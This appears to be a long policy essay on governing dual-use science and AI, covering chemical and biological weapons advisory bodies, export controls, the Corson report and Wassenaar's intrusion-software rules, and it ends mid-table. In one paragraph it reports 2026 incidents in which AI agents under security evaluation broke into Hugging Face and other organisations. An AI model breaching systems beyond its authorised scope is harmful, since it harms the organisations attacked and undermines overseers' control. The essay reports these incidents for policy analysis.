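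There is some evidence that leaving data out of training limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, and the model performed poorly on such viruses. Other researchers later trained it on some of the missing kind of data and recovered part of the ability. This weakens the case for relying on exclusion to make a freely downloadable model safe, but it supports controlling the data itself, since the researchers needed that data to restore the ability.

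The scheme can do little about the large public databases that people have already copied. It would be most useful for new measurements, and the paper proposes governing them separately. A funder could set a dataset's level when it approves the experiment, before any file exists to leak. This would also cover some computational work that the 2026 policy does not, because a team that wanted the most sensitive data would have to request it.

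Reviewers would still have to judge what a model might one day learn from each type of data, and better training methods could make today's harmless data more useful. After that, a database manager could look up the level, much as an exporter looks up an entry. The data levels, like the chemical schedules, would need regular revision, and the body in charge would have to decide what to do about files it had already released under a lower level.

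## The case for standing scientific advisory bodies

Any review trigger goes out of date unless someone who understands the science keeps checking it. Officials have to add new poisons to a schedule and raise a threshold as computers get faster. Reviewers who ask what an experiment might produce need to know what similar experiments have produced recently. A catch-all clause based on purpose covers new inventions without amendment, but a customs officer can't apply it to a machine without knowing that the machine can make nerve agents.

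Some people think governments put too much effort into the wording of their rules, and should appoint a permanent group of scientists to watch the field and advise on what the wording should cover. Governments often call in experts for a few months after something has gone wrong. Members of a permanent group stay for years, so they know the rules and can notice slow changes, such as software taking over work that used to need a trained chemist. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues for an independent body of this kind that can draw on extra specialists when it needs them.

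### The chemical weapons board

The OPCW has had a Scientific Advisory Board since the late 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires one so that the director-general can give member states specialist advice. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the board's 25 members serve rotating terms in a personal capacity, with an informal balance of regions and of men and women. A Brazilian chemist on the board would speak only for herself and could contradict Brazil's ambassador.

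Each of the board's temporary working groups brings in outsiders to study one subject. The board also writes a long report on developments in science for each review conference, held about every five years, where member states examine how the treaty is working.

The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of one of the temporary groups, traces the board's interest in AI to 2012, when the board noted that databases of chemicals were growing and that people were sharing more of this data around the world. The board discussed uses of AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017. In its 2018 report to the review conference, it included a section on big data and AI and recommended that the board and the OPCW's staff keep assessing the subject.

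The board followed this up four years later with a two-day workshop in June 2022. In February 2023 it told the next review conference that the OPCW should "closely monitor" AI-assisted chemistry. The director-general called in ten outside experts in April 2024 and announced a temporary working group on AI that July. Although the board had identified the subject early, the group didn't start work until January 2025, almost two years after the board's recommendation.

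### Fifteen experts and a one-year mandate

The AI group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Its mandate ran for calendar year 2025. The full group met three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, held online meetings in between, and heard 26 presentations. The EU and the United States provided funding, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

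The group's terms of reference named six technical areas:

- predicting how to make a chemical
- automated and remote production
- collecting, protecting and checking data
- predicting the properties of chemicals and the spectra that identify them
- combining data from several sensors
- simulation and training

The first area includes retrosynthesis software, which works backwards from a desired molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. The later areas are mostly about how the OPCW itself might use AI, as are half of the 16 recommendations the group published in March 2026. Those eight include software to help process countries' declarations, a secure chatbot for staff and the hiring of data scientists.

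The group's first recommendation was that the OPCW continue to monitor AI through regular staff assessments, meetings of experts or small groups drawn from the board. The group, whose own mandate had just ended, reasoned that AI was changing too fast for any single, time-limited study to remain sufficient, which is the argument for a permanent body. However, the board had already recommended monitoring in 2018 and 2023, and repeating the recommendation doesn't settle what the OPCW should do if it finds something alarming.

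The group's second recommendation is formal monitoring of automated laboratories, including contact with leading developers, technical assessments and exercises that test real uses. Some of these laboratories take orders over the internet and use robots to carry out the chemistry. The group warns that such laboratories could change the traditional signs of weapons work. Inspectors may expect a weapons programme to have buildings and trained chemists, but a customer who rents a robotic laboratory may need fewer of both.

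### A list of vendors and a list of warning signs

The group also recommended that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of vendors that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools, whether open-source or proprietary, that the public can use without an identity check. The OPCW would then try to make these companies aware of the risks and encourage them to govern their products actively.

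A company on this watch list would hear from the OPCW but have no obligations to it, so the list could include many companies without burdening any of them much. It would work best with firms that haven't thought about chemical weapons but would add a check on users once someone raised the matter. It would do much less about an open-source program that thousands of people have already copied, since its developers can't check who uses those copies.

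The group also recommended drawing up indicators of AI misuse to help national authorities recognise it. It suggested four as a start: acquiring or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate context, unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform, sensitive queries sent through an anonymised connection, and rapidly making trial versions of new precursors. The OPCW might hold workshops with national experts to develop the list.

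These indicators resemble the red flags that American officials give exporters. But the company that runs a synthesis platform can best see its queries, and a government chemist may never see them. The indicators therefore depend partly on the vendor list, which tells the OPCW which companies to ask. The last indicator would also fit routine work at many drug companies, so officials would have to combine it with something else, such as a customer who can't explain what the precursors are for.

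The group also recommended using AI to find gaps in the chemical schedules by mapping chemicals closely related to known warfare agents and possible new ways to make those agents from only uncontrolled ingredients. Such a map might have revealed a hybrid like the one that poisoned Navalny before anyone used it. The map would also be dangerous, so the OPCW would have to share enough of it for states to amend the schedules without showing everyone else how to make the agents.

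### A body for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific board. Its members consider new science mainly at review conferences, which take place about every five years. The most recent one met in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT first appeared, and the next is due in 2027.

The 2022 conference decided to develop a permanent mechanism for scientific advice and left the design to a working group that is open to all member states and decides by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes the plan as of that October. Each member state could nominate one expert to an open Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the subjects assigned to it. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would meet twice for three days and use that review to write a report with findings and recommendations.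 Temporary groups of up to 15 people, including outsiders, could study narrow questions. The draft gives none of these bodies authority over policy.

UNIDIR describes the two-part design as a way to balance broad participation with focused technical work. If all 189 member states sent an expert and each spoke for ten minutes, a single round would take more than 31 hours, or over five UN meeting days of six hours. A committee of 25 can draft a report, but at least 164 states would have no expert on it, and some of them might distrust the result if they had no part in the earlier stage.

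### Whose experts they would be

Negotiators have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals, but they have argued over how to ensure this. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a February argument over how to replace a committee member who drops out. Letting her government name the replacement would suggest that she had represented it all along. Many delegations preferred to let the chair choose. In August the negotiators agreed on a compromise in which member states would meet informally to choose the replacement.

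Delegations also disagreed over who gets a seat. Many wanted the text to aim for a fair balance of regions and of men and women. The United States wanted to delete such references, and in August it was the only delegation not to join a consensus on new wording.

Conflicts of interest proved harder to settle. A member who advises on an AI tool for designing proteins might own shares in the company that sells it. The draft calls for experts to disclose such interests. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates asked on 18 August what would happen to an expert who failed to disclose them, and whether the country that had nominated her would be at fault, but they left both questions open.

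Richard Guthrie, who writes these accounts and has sat on advisory committees, points out that experts take the forms seriously because a false declaration can damage an expert's reputation and future funding. This is reassuring about university scientists, but less so about the experts from defence and military organisations whom the October draft also allows, because their careers may depend on the ministry that nominated them.

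The negotiators did settle how often the scientists should report. Some delegations wanted annual reports, while others wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider the reports. On 19 August they agreed that the Review Group would report to member states every year and that the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. If the scientists had reported only every five years, they could have spotted a dangerous new method in the first year and had no formal way to report it until the fifth.

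In February the negotiators argued over who may create a temporary group. Some wanted to leave the decision to the review conference, which could mean waiting years. The October draft instead used a silence procedure, in which a proposal goes ahead unless a government objects by a deadline. This is quick when nobody objects, but any one government can block a proposal. By 20 August the negotiators had agreed on a paragraph under which such groups "may be established for a specific time".

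Even an agreed mechanism might not be permanent. In the United Nations transcript of an August meeting, the chair reads out a clause under which the review conference would assess the mechanism and decide whether to renew its mandate. In February some delegations had wanted the mechanism to continue unless a conference ended it. Because the forum works by consensus, one determined government could probably end the mechanism under a renewal clause by blocking agreement.

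### What is left for December

By the end of the August session, the treaty's support unit calculated that delegations had agreed to 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally. The talks were further from agreement than this suggests. The chair had set aside two of the hardest subjects, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting of member states, and both affect the scientific mechanism. Governments have also accepted each paragraph only on the assumption that they will accept the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks.

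The scientific mechanism is paired with another that would support international cooperation and assistance, and some delegations want the two to have equal prominence. A dispute over aid money or export restrictions could therefore block the scientific body too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, reports in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* that controls on transfers remained deeply contested in August. Guthrie writes that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft.

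The last session is due to take place in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. If the negotiators finish, the 2027 review conference can adopt the mechanism. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants the 2027 conference to put parts of the package into effect immediately, because the following conference will not meet until 2032.

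### Watch lists already at work

Other organisations can start monitoring emerging technologies without a treaty. UNIDIR runs the Science and Technology Watchtower project, which brings scientists and diplomats together and helps produce technical briefs on these technologies. On 20 and 21 August it held two meetings alongside the negotiations. Speakers drew on the experience of the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, whose advice had an impact only once someone had explained it to diplomats, for instance in a short brief or an informal conversation.

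UNIDIR reports that speakers at the second meeting presented practical tools, including the Risk Index Observatory from RAND, an American research organisation. The index places AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, on a graded scale of risk. The aim is to flag the most dangerous abilities early without blanket restrictions on responsible research.

Because the index grades tools, an analyst can give one a middling grade and look again when someone improves it, whereas under most control lists an export official must either list an item or leave it off. A funder might ask for a safety plan only from projects that use high-graded tools. RAND can't require any of this, so the index has practical effects only if funders, journals or developers decide to use it. Publishing a ranking of the most dangerous tools could also help people who want to misuse them, but few reviewers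 would benefit from the ranking if it were kept secret.

VERTIC, a treaty verification group, and King's College London mapped routes from obtaining a germ to turning it into a weapon and noted what an outsider might observe along the way. They found gaps when they compared these signs with the information that member states already exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention. Their work resembles the OPCW group's list of misuse indicators, but it covers the whole route to a weapon, while the OPCW group concentrated on the part where AI helps.

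### Two scientific reviews of AI

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now summarise the science on AI in general. Governments commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
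|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them, without recommending policies | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI for all UN member states, with no regulatory role |
| Membership | Nearly 100 experts for the first full edition, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | 40 scientists and experts from 37 countries |
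| First output | Interim version in May 2024, full report in January 2025 | Preliminary report on 1 July 2026, full assessment due in 2027 |

The UN panel covers a wider subject than the AI Safety Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including security, the economy, the environment, human rights and child safety. The panel's report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (6 and 7 July in Geneva, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*). The AI Safety Report has more room for the AI abilities that would worry a research reviewer. Neither is responsible for marking particular research projects or subfields for review.

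The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports Ressa's explanation that the panel included only findings that had broad scientific consensus. Governments will find it hard to dismiss findings that 40 experts from 37 countries accept, but this rule tends to leave out the first signs of a new danger, which are usually a few experiments that specialists still dispute. The panel itself warned that governments may lose the chance to act if they wait for clear evidence.

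Advisory bodies can publish their disagreements as well as their agreed findings. Speakers at UNIDIR's August meeting recommended recording dissenting views in the final report, which they considered legitimate and often more useful than forced agreement. The October draft for the biological treaty also provides for minority views. The AI Safety Report sets out where its experts disagree, so readers can see that a danger is disputed instead of finding it left out.

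### Advice that binds nobody

A weakness of all these bodies is that governments can ignore them. The board in The Hague can't amend a schedule, and Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the UN panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The EU's scientific panel on AI can go further by issuing formal alerts.

The record so far is mixed. Four months after the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW's advisers recommended that states consider amending the schedules, and the states took almost seventeen more months to do it. It is hard to give the scientists much of the credit, since the poisoning had already shown the need for the change. The US government did not adopt a definition like the one its biosecurity advisers had proposed in 2007 until five years later, when the bird flu controversy prompted it to act, and it never introduced the lighter restrictions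 that the 1982 committee had suggested.

The OPCW acted on its board's advice about AI, though slowly. That advice was unusually easy to follow, because it was mostly for the board and staff to study the subject further, and no government had to give anything up. A recommendation to restrict a profitable technology would be harder to follow.

Scientific advisers can also lack the facts. In 2011, the OPCW's board could not confirm the claims about Novichoks, although several governments knew they were true. Independent scientists who work from open sources will miss whatever governments or companies keep secret. A few companies hold much of the relevant evidence on AI, and the UN panel warned that many countries can't independently evaluate the most advanced systems.

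Defenders reply that binding power would ruin the advice. Governments that had to obey a scientific body would choose its members carefully, and would probably send diplomats. The negotiations in Geneva support this, since countries have argued for months about replacements and regional balance on a committee with no binding power. The speakers at UNIDIR's meeting agreed that any mechanism should remain strictly advisory.

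Scientific advice can have some influence without being binding. The OPCW's director-general published a written response to the board's 2023 report, and governments could promise to do the same by a fixed date, with reasons for any advice they reject. They would also need officials who know how to use scientific advice. Before the 2022 conference, diplomats working on the biological treaty had received a good deal of help in understanding how such advice works. Guthrie estimates that by February 2026, routine changes of posting had left perhaps a handful of them still involved.

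## The case against controlling basic research by subject

Some scientists think governments should do very little to control basic research, even in fields that scientific advisers say look dangerous. They accept that the details of a weapon must stay secret, but they object when officials restrict who may study or publish on a whole subject, such as microelectronics or machine learning, because of what someone might one day do with it.

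The fullest statement of this view is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the study because American officials feared that the Soviet Union was improving its weapons with research from American universities.

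### Security by accomplishment

The panel thought a country stays safe mainly by inventing things faster than its rivals, a strategy it named "security by accomplishment". Scientists work faster when they can build on the newest results, have strangers find their mistakes and borrow methods from distant fields. As an example, the panel credited America's later lead in civilian and military electronics and computers to engineers freely sharing what they knew about the transistor in the early 1950s.

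Restrictions could also weaken defence directly. Scientists compete to publish, so the best would move away from subjects they could not publish on, which would be the subjects that mattered most to the armed forces.

Controls by subject would mostly affect harmless work. The panel expected basic research to be applied perhaps 10 or 20 years later, often in unexpected ways, so officials trying to stop the dangerous part would have to restrict wide areas of science. The restrictions would bind universities but would not change what spies do.

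Rivals would probably acquire the same knowledge anyway. The United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of all technology, and some advanced countries, including Sweden and Switzerland, did not belong to the Western group that coordinated export controls. The panel also noted that, even without espionage, the use of the atomic bomb showed every trained physicist that such a bomb was possible and gave strong hints about how it worked.

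The panel had some evidence for its confidence. It examined cases in which the Soviet Union had obtained critical technology, and was shown no documented case that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Known losses came through equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. But the panel warned that the lack of documented cases did not mean the Soviets weren't trying. It would also be hard to trace a weapon back to a paper that its designers had read ten years earlier. The panel also considered only whether a rival army would gain, but a published method that helps a criminal is dangerous even if every government already has it.

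One objection is about liberty. The panel thought that even a small step towards government censorship would do great harm to American society, and it cited the constitutional guarantee of free speech. In 1996 a federal court in California agreed with Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish an encryption program, that source code is a form of speech. It is less clear whether a file of AI model weights would count as speech.

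### The "gray area" test

The panel did leave room for some restrictions. It proposed that no area of university research should face any limit on access or communication unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science turns into applications quickly.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
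3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies, proteins designed to stick to one target, was moving fast but had no evident military use, so it did not meet the second condition. Aerodynamics was plainly useful to air forces, but it was a mature field, so it did not meet the first. The panel's clearest example of a gray area was part of microelectronics.

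The mention of production techniques reflects a distinction between science and know-how. A factory can do little with a published theory of how a chip works without the "recipe" for making one, which people usually learn by working beside those who know it. The panel therefore worried more about a visitor who spent a year on a project than about someone who read the resulting paper.

For research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the panel would have allowed two restrictions, both written into the research contract. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working on the project, though not from classrooms or buildings. It could also ask to see a manuscript when the author sent it to a journal, and would then have 60 days to request changes but could not require them. The panel wanted officials to count such restrictions. It opposed using export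 rules for gray areas and doubted that the voluntary review of cryptography papers would suit most other fields.

### The 1985 directive

President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually cited as NSDD-189, defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development and production. Federally funded fundamental research was to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the work, and it was supposed to consider this before awarding the grant.

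If classification is the only way to restrict basic research, a researcher knows whether her work is restricted. An official worried about a project must either classify it, which most universities would refuse to accept, or leave it alone.

The *Physics Today* editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive but said it would have to be judged by its results. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole. The directive's final sentence does allow restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control law is a statute. Later administrations nevertheless kept the policy. According to the National Academies, Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it after the September 2001 attacks, and Ashton Carter did so in 2010.

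### What American export rules leave out

Export law has its own exemptions, which apply whether or not the government paid for the work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* section exempts unclassified technology and software from the main export rules once anyone can get it and pass it on freely, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal also counts if the author intends it to become public. The section makes exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that a machine can use directly to make certain guns or their frames. So officials can remove a subject from the exemption if they are worried enough about it.

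A second exemption covers unpublished results if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that the work qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. A doctoral student can therefore discuss a half-finished experiment with a foreign colleague without a licence. But the exemption covers only results. Controlled technology that scientists use along the way stays controlled, according to *Fundamental Research*, guidance from SLAC, a federal laboratory at Stanford.

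For AI, the line falls roughly as follows:

| Work | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| A student's new training method, meant for a conference | Yes |
| A company's paper on how language models store facts, delayed briefly for a patent check | Yes |
| Model weights that anyone may download and pass on | Yes |
| A university project whose sponsor can forbid publication | No, until the restriction ends |
| A company's secret training method, or weights that it keeps to itself | No |
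| Closed weights that a company lends to a university | The weights no; findings meant for publication yes |

The exemption depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, not on where they work. If a company plans to publish a result but then decides to keep it proprietary, it loses the exemption and the export rules apply. The company may still not need a licence, because the bureau has removed its entry for model weights, but it has to watch for forbidden users and uses.

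### The control on intrusion software

Opponents of controls by subject have a good modern example in computer security. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the export of tools for breaking into computers. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the drafters wanted to curb surveillance products such as FinFisher, whose maker marketed it to secret police agencies. Access Now, a digital-rights group, also cites the Italian company Hacking Team.

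The drafters defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. The control covered systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The drafters apparently left it out so that researchers could go on exchanging samples of malicious code.

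Security researchers thought the plan had failed. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that changing a program's normal path is as basic to software engineering as saws and hammers are to carpentry. Antivirus programs do it, and so does Detours, a Microsoft library for repairing software while it runs. The drafters had exempted a few kinds of tool, such as debuggers, but security work needs many others. The control also covered programs that generate attacks automatically, which researchers write to show which flaws a company should fix first.

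One proposal was to control software that secretly sends people's data out of a computer without permission, because spying is impossible without that step. Such a rule would target the harm without restricting the technique.

Access Now thought part of the confusion arose because the definition was separate from the list of controlled items, so some of the alarm may have come from people who read only the definition. But the American draft rule confirmed several of the fears. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (20 May 2015) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It covered products that companies use to attack their own networks in search of weaknesses, as well as "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers. Officials would by default refuse a licence for any tool that could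 exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker, and could ask an applicant for source code.

The exemption for published work helped less than it seemed to. A researcher who finds a serious flaw normally tells the manufacturer privately so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. Under the draft, the researcher might have needed a licence to send a detailed private report to a foreign manufacturer, although posting the same details on a public website would not have required one.

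The bureau had asked whether the rule would hurt legitimate research, and many people said it would. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* found that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for security research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) joined other groups in a submission that described abuses made possible by surveillance exports and asked for narrower wording.

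The United States then went back to the other Wassenaar members. They narrowed the control from software that operates or communicates with intrusion software to software for its "command and control", according to Wassenaar Arrangement slides on changes between 2012 and 2016. In December 2017 they also exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability to those who can fix it or to respond to an attack. A separate note excluded software limited to delivering updates with the owner's permission. The United States did not adopt the corrected control until October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

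The critics were right about the wording, and the members spent four years repairing it. It is less clear how much research the original control stopped, because the critics argued mainly from the text and from examples. The outcome also doesn't show that governments should leave the subject alone, because the members kept the control on spyware and exempted the activities that defenders need, which is close to what most of the critics had asked for.

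### Openness and AI

A new training method for language models would easily meet the first condition of the Corson test, since companies can put one to use within months. It might meet the second, because training is a kind of production technique. It would usually fail the fourth, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish capable models and explain much of how they made them. By the panel's reasoning, the method should circulate freely.

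A leading company's complete recipe for its best model is a harder case, since outsiders don't have it and it could well meet all four conditions. Companies now mostly keep such recipes secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Much AI research remains open, including most university work and many company papers on particular methods, but publications leave out most of how the strongest models were made.

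Incidents in 2026 have added to the argument. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. People who favour openness can point out that these were company models in private tests, so restricting published AI research would not have prevented either case. Outsiders could learn from the break-ins because the companies and independent investigators published accounts of them. A broad control on research into AI attacks might hamper the people writing such accounts, as the intrusion-software control threatened to do.

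The July cases are better evidence for rules on how companies run their tests than for restricting a subject of research. A supporter of controls could answer that a published recipe for training such agents would let laboratories with weaker safeguards build them too, which is a real danger.

### Exemptions written for universities

The protections for open research now cover little of the most advanced AI work. NSDD-189 applies to federally funded research at "colleges, universities and laboratories", but the leading AI companies mostly fund their own research. The export-control exemption also does not cover anything a company keeps secret. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013), an older edition of the rules, made this explicit.

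The directive's remedy, classification, doesn't fit these companies either. As the National Academies described the law in 2017, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, with exceptions for nuclear-weapons information and certain patent applications. AI research that a company funds itself would normally fall outside all of these categories.

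The argument from openness is weaker where companies keep their work secret. The panel defended free communication because it lets outside experts catch errors and build on results. If a company never lets outsiders see its training methods, a confidential review of them does very little harm to science. The review might still slow the company down, or the reviewers might be careless with its secrets, but those are ordinary objections to regulation.

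According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the exemption also helped make the 2025 rule on model weights largely symbolic. A company would have needed a licence to send closed weights to even one customer in many countries, but not to put them on the internet for everyone.

People can defend open science without defending the release of model weights without review. The Corson panel separated scientific results from the recipes that turn them into products, and a weights file is closer to a finished product than to a recipe. A rule could exempt a paper describing a training method and still require review before the weights go online.

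## Which approach catches new technology sooner

Each side of this dispute can find cases that suit it, so a fairer way to compare the triggers is to record the same three dates for every case: when somebody knew of the danger, when each trigger's wording covered it, and when anyone acted. In the bird flu case, the outcome-based category came first. The Fink report's seven categories, published in 2004, included experiments that help a microbe spread, eight years before the two bird flu teams published, but the report was only advice. The federal policy came in March 2012, during the dispute over the papers. A clause about purpose would never have covered the work, because it was done for public health.

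The test has to use the wording that existed at the time, since anyone can now draft a rule that would have caught the bird flu experiments. The same test works for a list of fields that a government named several years ago.

### The AI subfields that Washington named in 2018

The most useful list for this purpose is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), the notice that opened the American search for emerging technologies. Published on 19 November 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, it listed 14 "representative" categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The bureau gave the public 30 days to comment on how to find the technologies within them that mattered to national security.

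The second category, AI and machine learning, had eleven subfields: neural networks and deep learning, evolutionary and genetic computation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), computer vision, expert systems, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets.

| What mattered later | Nearest wording in 2018 | Result |
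|---|---|---|
| AI chips | AI chipsets | Named |
| Renting out computing power for AI | AI cloud technologies | Named, without detail |
| Faked voices and videos | Voice cloning, deepfakes | Named |
| Large general-purpose models | Deep learning; natural language processing, such as machine translation | Too broad to guide anyone |
| Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision | Planning, such as scheduling and game playing; reinforcement learning | Too broad to guide anyone |
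| AI systems that do AI research | None | Absent |

The notice worked best for products that companies sell, such as chips, which have makers, buyers and customs forms. But officials were slow to act on it. American controls on chips began in October 2022, almost four years after the notice, and the rule on renting out advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, exactly eight years after the notice named AI cloud technologies.

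Large language models are harder to score. They are neural networks and they process language, so a defender of the notice could claim two hits. But a university security officer who read "neural networks and deep learning" in 2018 would have found that it covered most of the machine learning group and gave no reason to pay more attention to a program for predicting the next word than to a translation app. Google researchers had already published the transformer in 2017, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, all current frontier models use that design. But officials would have had to pick that paper out from thousands of others.

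The notice never mentions automated AI research, although there is now some evidence that it matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders must largely take the conclusion on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the newsletter writer thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up,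 even though they were already watching the subject.

In fairness to the bureau, it was requesting suggestions, including other categories to review, and it disclaimed any wish to control fundamental research. The table also depends on hindsight and on its author's concerns. Someone concerned mainly with surveillance would rate the notice higher, since it had a separate category for identifying people by face or voice.

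The officials may not have been looking far ahead, either. *Identifying and defining emerging technologies subject to control* (2018), a comment by trade lawyers that month, noted that the categories largely matched those in a report on China that a Pentagon innovation unit issued earlier that year. A list that officials assemble from other lists will tend to contain technologies that people are already discussing.

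The name of a field can change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), follows an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An exporter who searches future American rules for "AI" may miss some of them.

### Two audits of a list that nobody kept up

The Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List was a much longer-running effort than the 2018 notice, which was a single document. It began in 1980 under a law passed the year before, and described technologies whose export could significantly strengthen another country's armed forces, along with the performance levels at which they became critical. The list restricted nothing itself, but it was supposed to guide the Commerce Department's decisions about what to control. A companion list covered technologies that were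 further off.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined both lists in *Defense Technologies* (2006). The main list had 20 sections, and the Pentagon aimed to update each at least every four years. Nine sections, including some covering technologies related to weapons, communications and biological warfare, had gone ten years without an update. Nearly half of the companion list had gone more than five years without one.

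The checks on new entries were weak too. Working groups of volunteers from government, industry and universities wrote the updates, and offices across the Pentagon then had 30 days to comment. The programme counted silence as agreement. But a quarter of the reviewers had not reviewed the lists, and more than a third said they lacked the technical knowledge to do so. Managers took the small number of comments as a sign that the process worked well.

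Hardly anyone used the list for its original purpose. In 1996 the Air Force told its staff not to rely on it for export decisions and to use it only as a desk reference or dictionary. The Pentagon's own export control office ignored it. So did the Commerce Department, which found that the list included goods Commerce had decided not to control, such as microprocessors at performance levels it no longer restricted. As early as 1982, auditors reported complaints that the entries were too vague for daily use.

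The Pentagon then tried to repair the programme. It doubled the yearly budget to $4 million and, in 2008, required an update of every section every two years. According to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), experts updated 15 of the 20 sections in 2009. In 2011 the Pentagon stopped the updates for lack of money, disbanded the working groups and took the public version off the internet. By January 2013 no section met the two-year rule. The companion list's sections on biological and biomedical technology dated from 1999.

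Export officials said that they did not miss the list. The Pentagon's export office had about 50 engineers, who talked regularly to industry and could call on other specialists. An official from the list's programme replied that this method left no record of past decisions and did not ensure that the same question would get the same answer. His objection is good, but the export officials had found that asking an engineer worked better than reading an old entry on the list.

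Other offices still depended on the list in 2013. The people who protect weapons against reverse engineering had built it into their software, and a counter-espionage agency used it to sort the technologies that foreign buyers were trying to obtain. The broad headings served that agency well because it did not need precise performance figures. One advantage of naming fields is that a heading such as "lasers" stays useful for years after a figure for a particular laser has gone out of date.

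The audits measured how old the list was and who consulted it, but not how many dangerous exports went through because an entry was missing. They therefore can't show how much harm the neglect did. They do suggest that a list goes out of date quickly when no decision depends on it. GAO later closed its 2013 recommendations as implemented, citing classified or sensitive information, so the public cannot see what took the list's place.

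### How far AI moves between revisions

The Pentagon's two-year rule was strict by the standards of such lists, but it may be far too slow for AI. METR tests AI systems on many tasks, estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which a system would succeed half the time. Anthropic reports that this length, called the "time horizon", has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

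A task length that doubles every four months grows 8-fold in a year and 64-fold in two years. If a list describes systems that can do a one-hour task, then after a year the newest systems can do a task that takes a full eight-hour working day, and after two years one that takes 64 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in four years |
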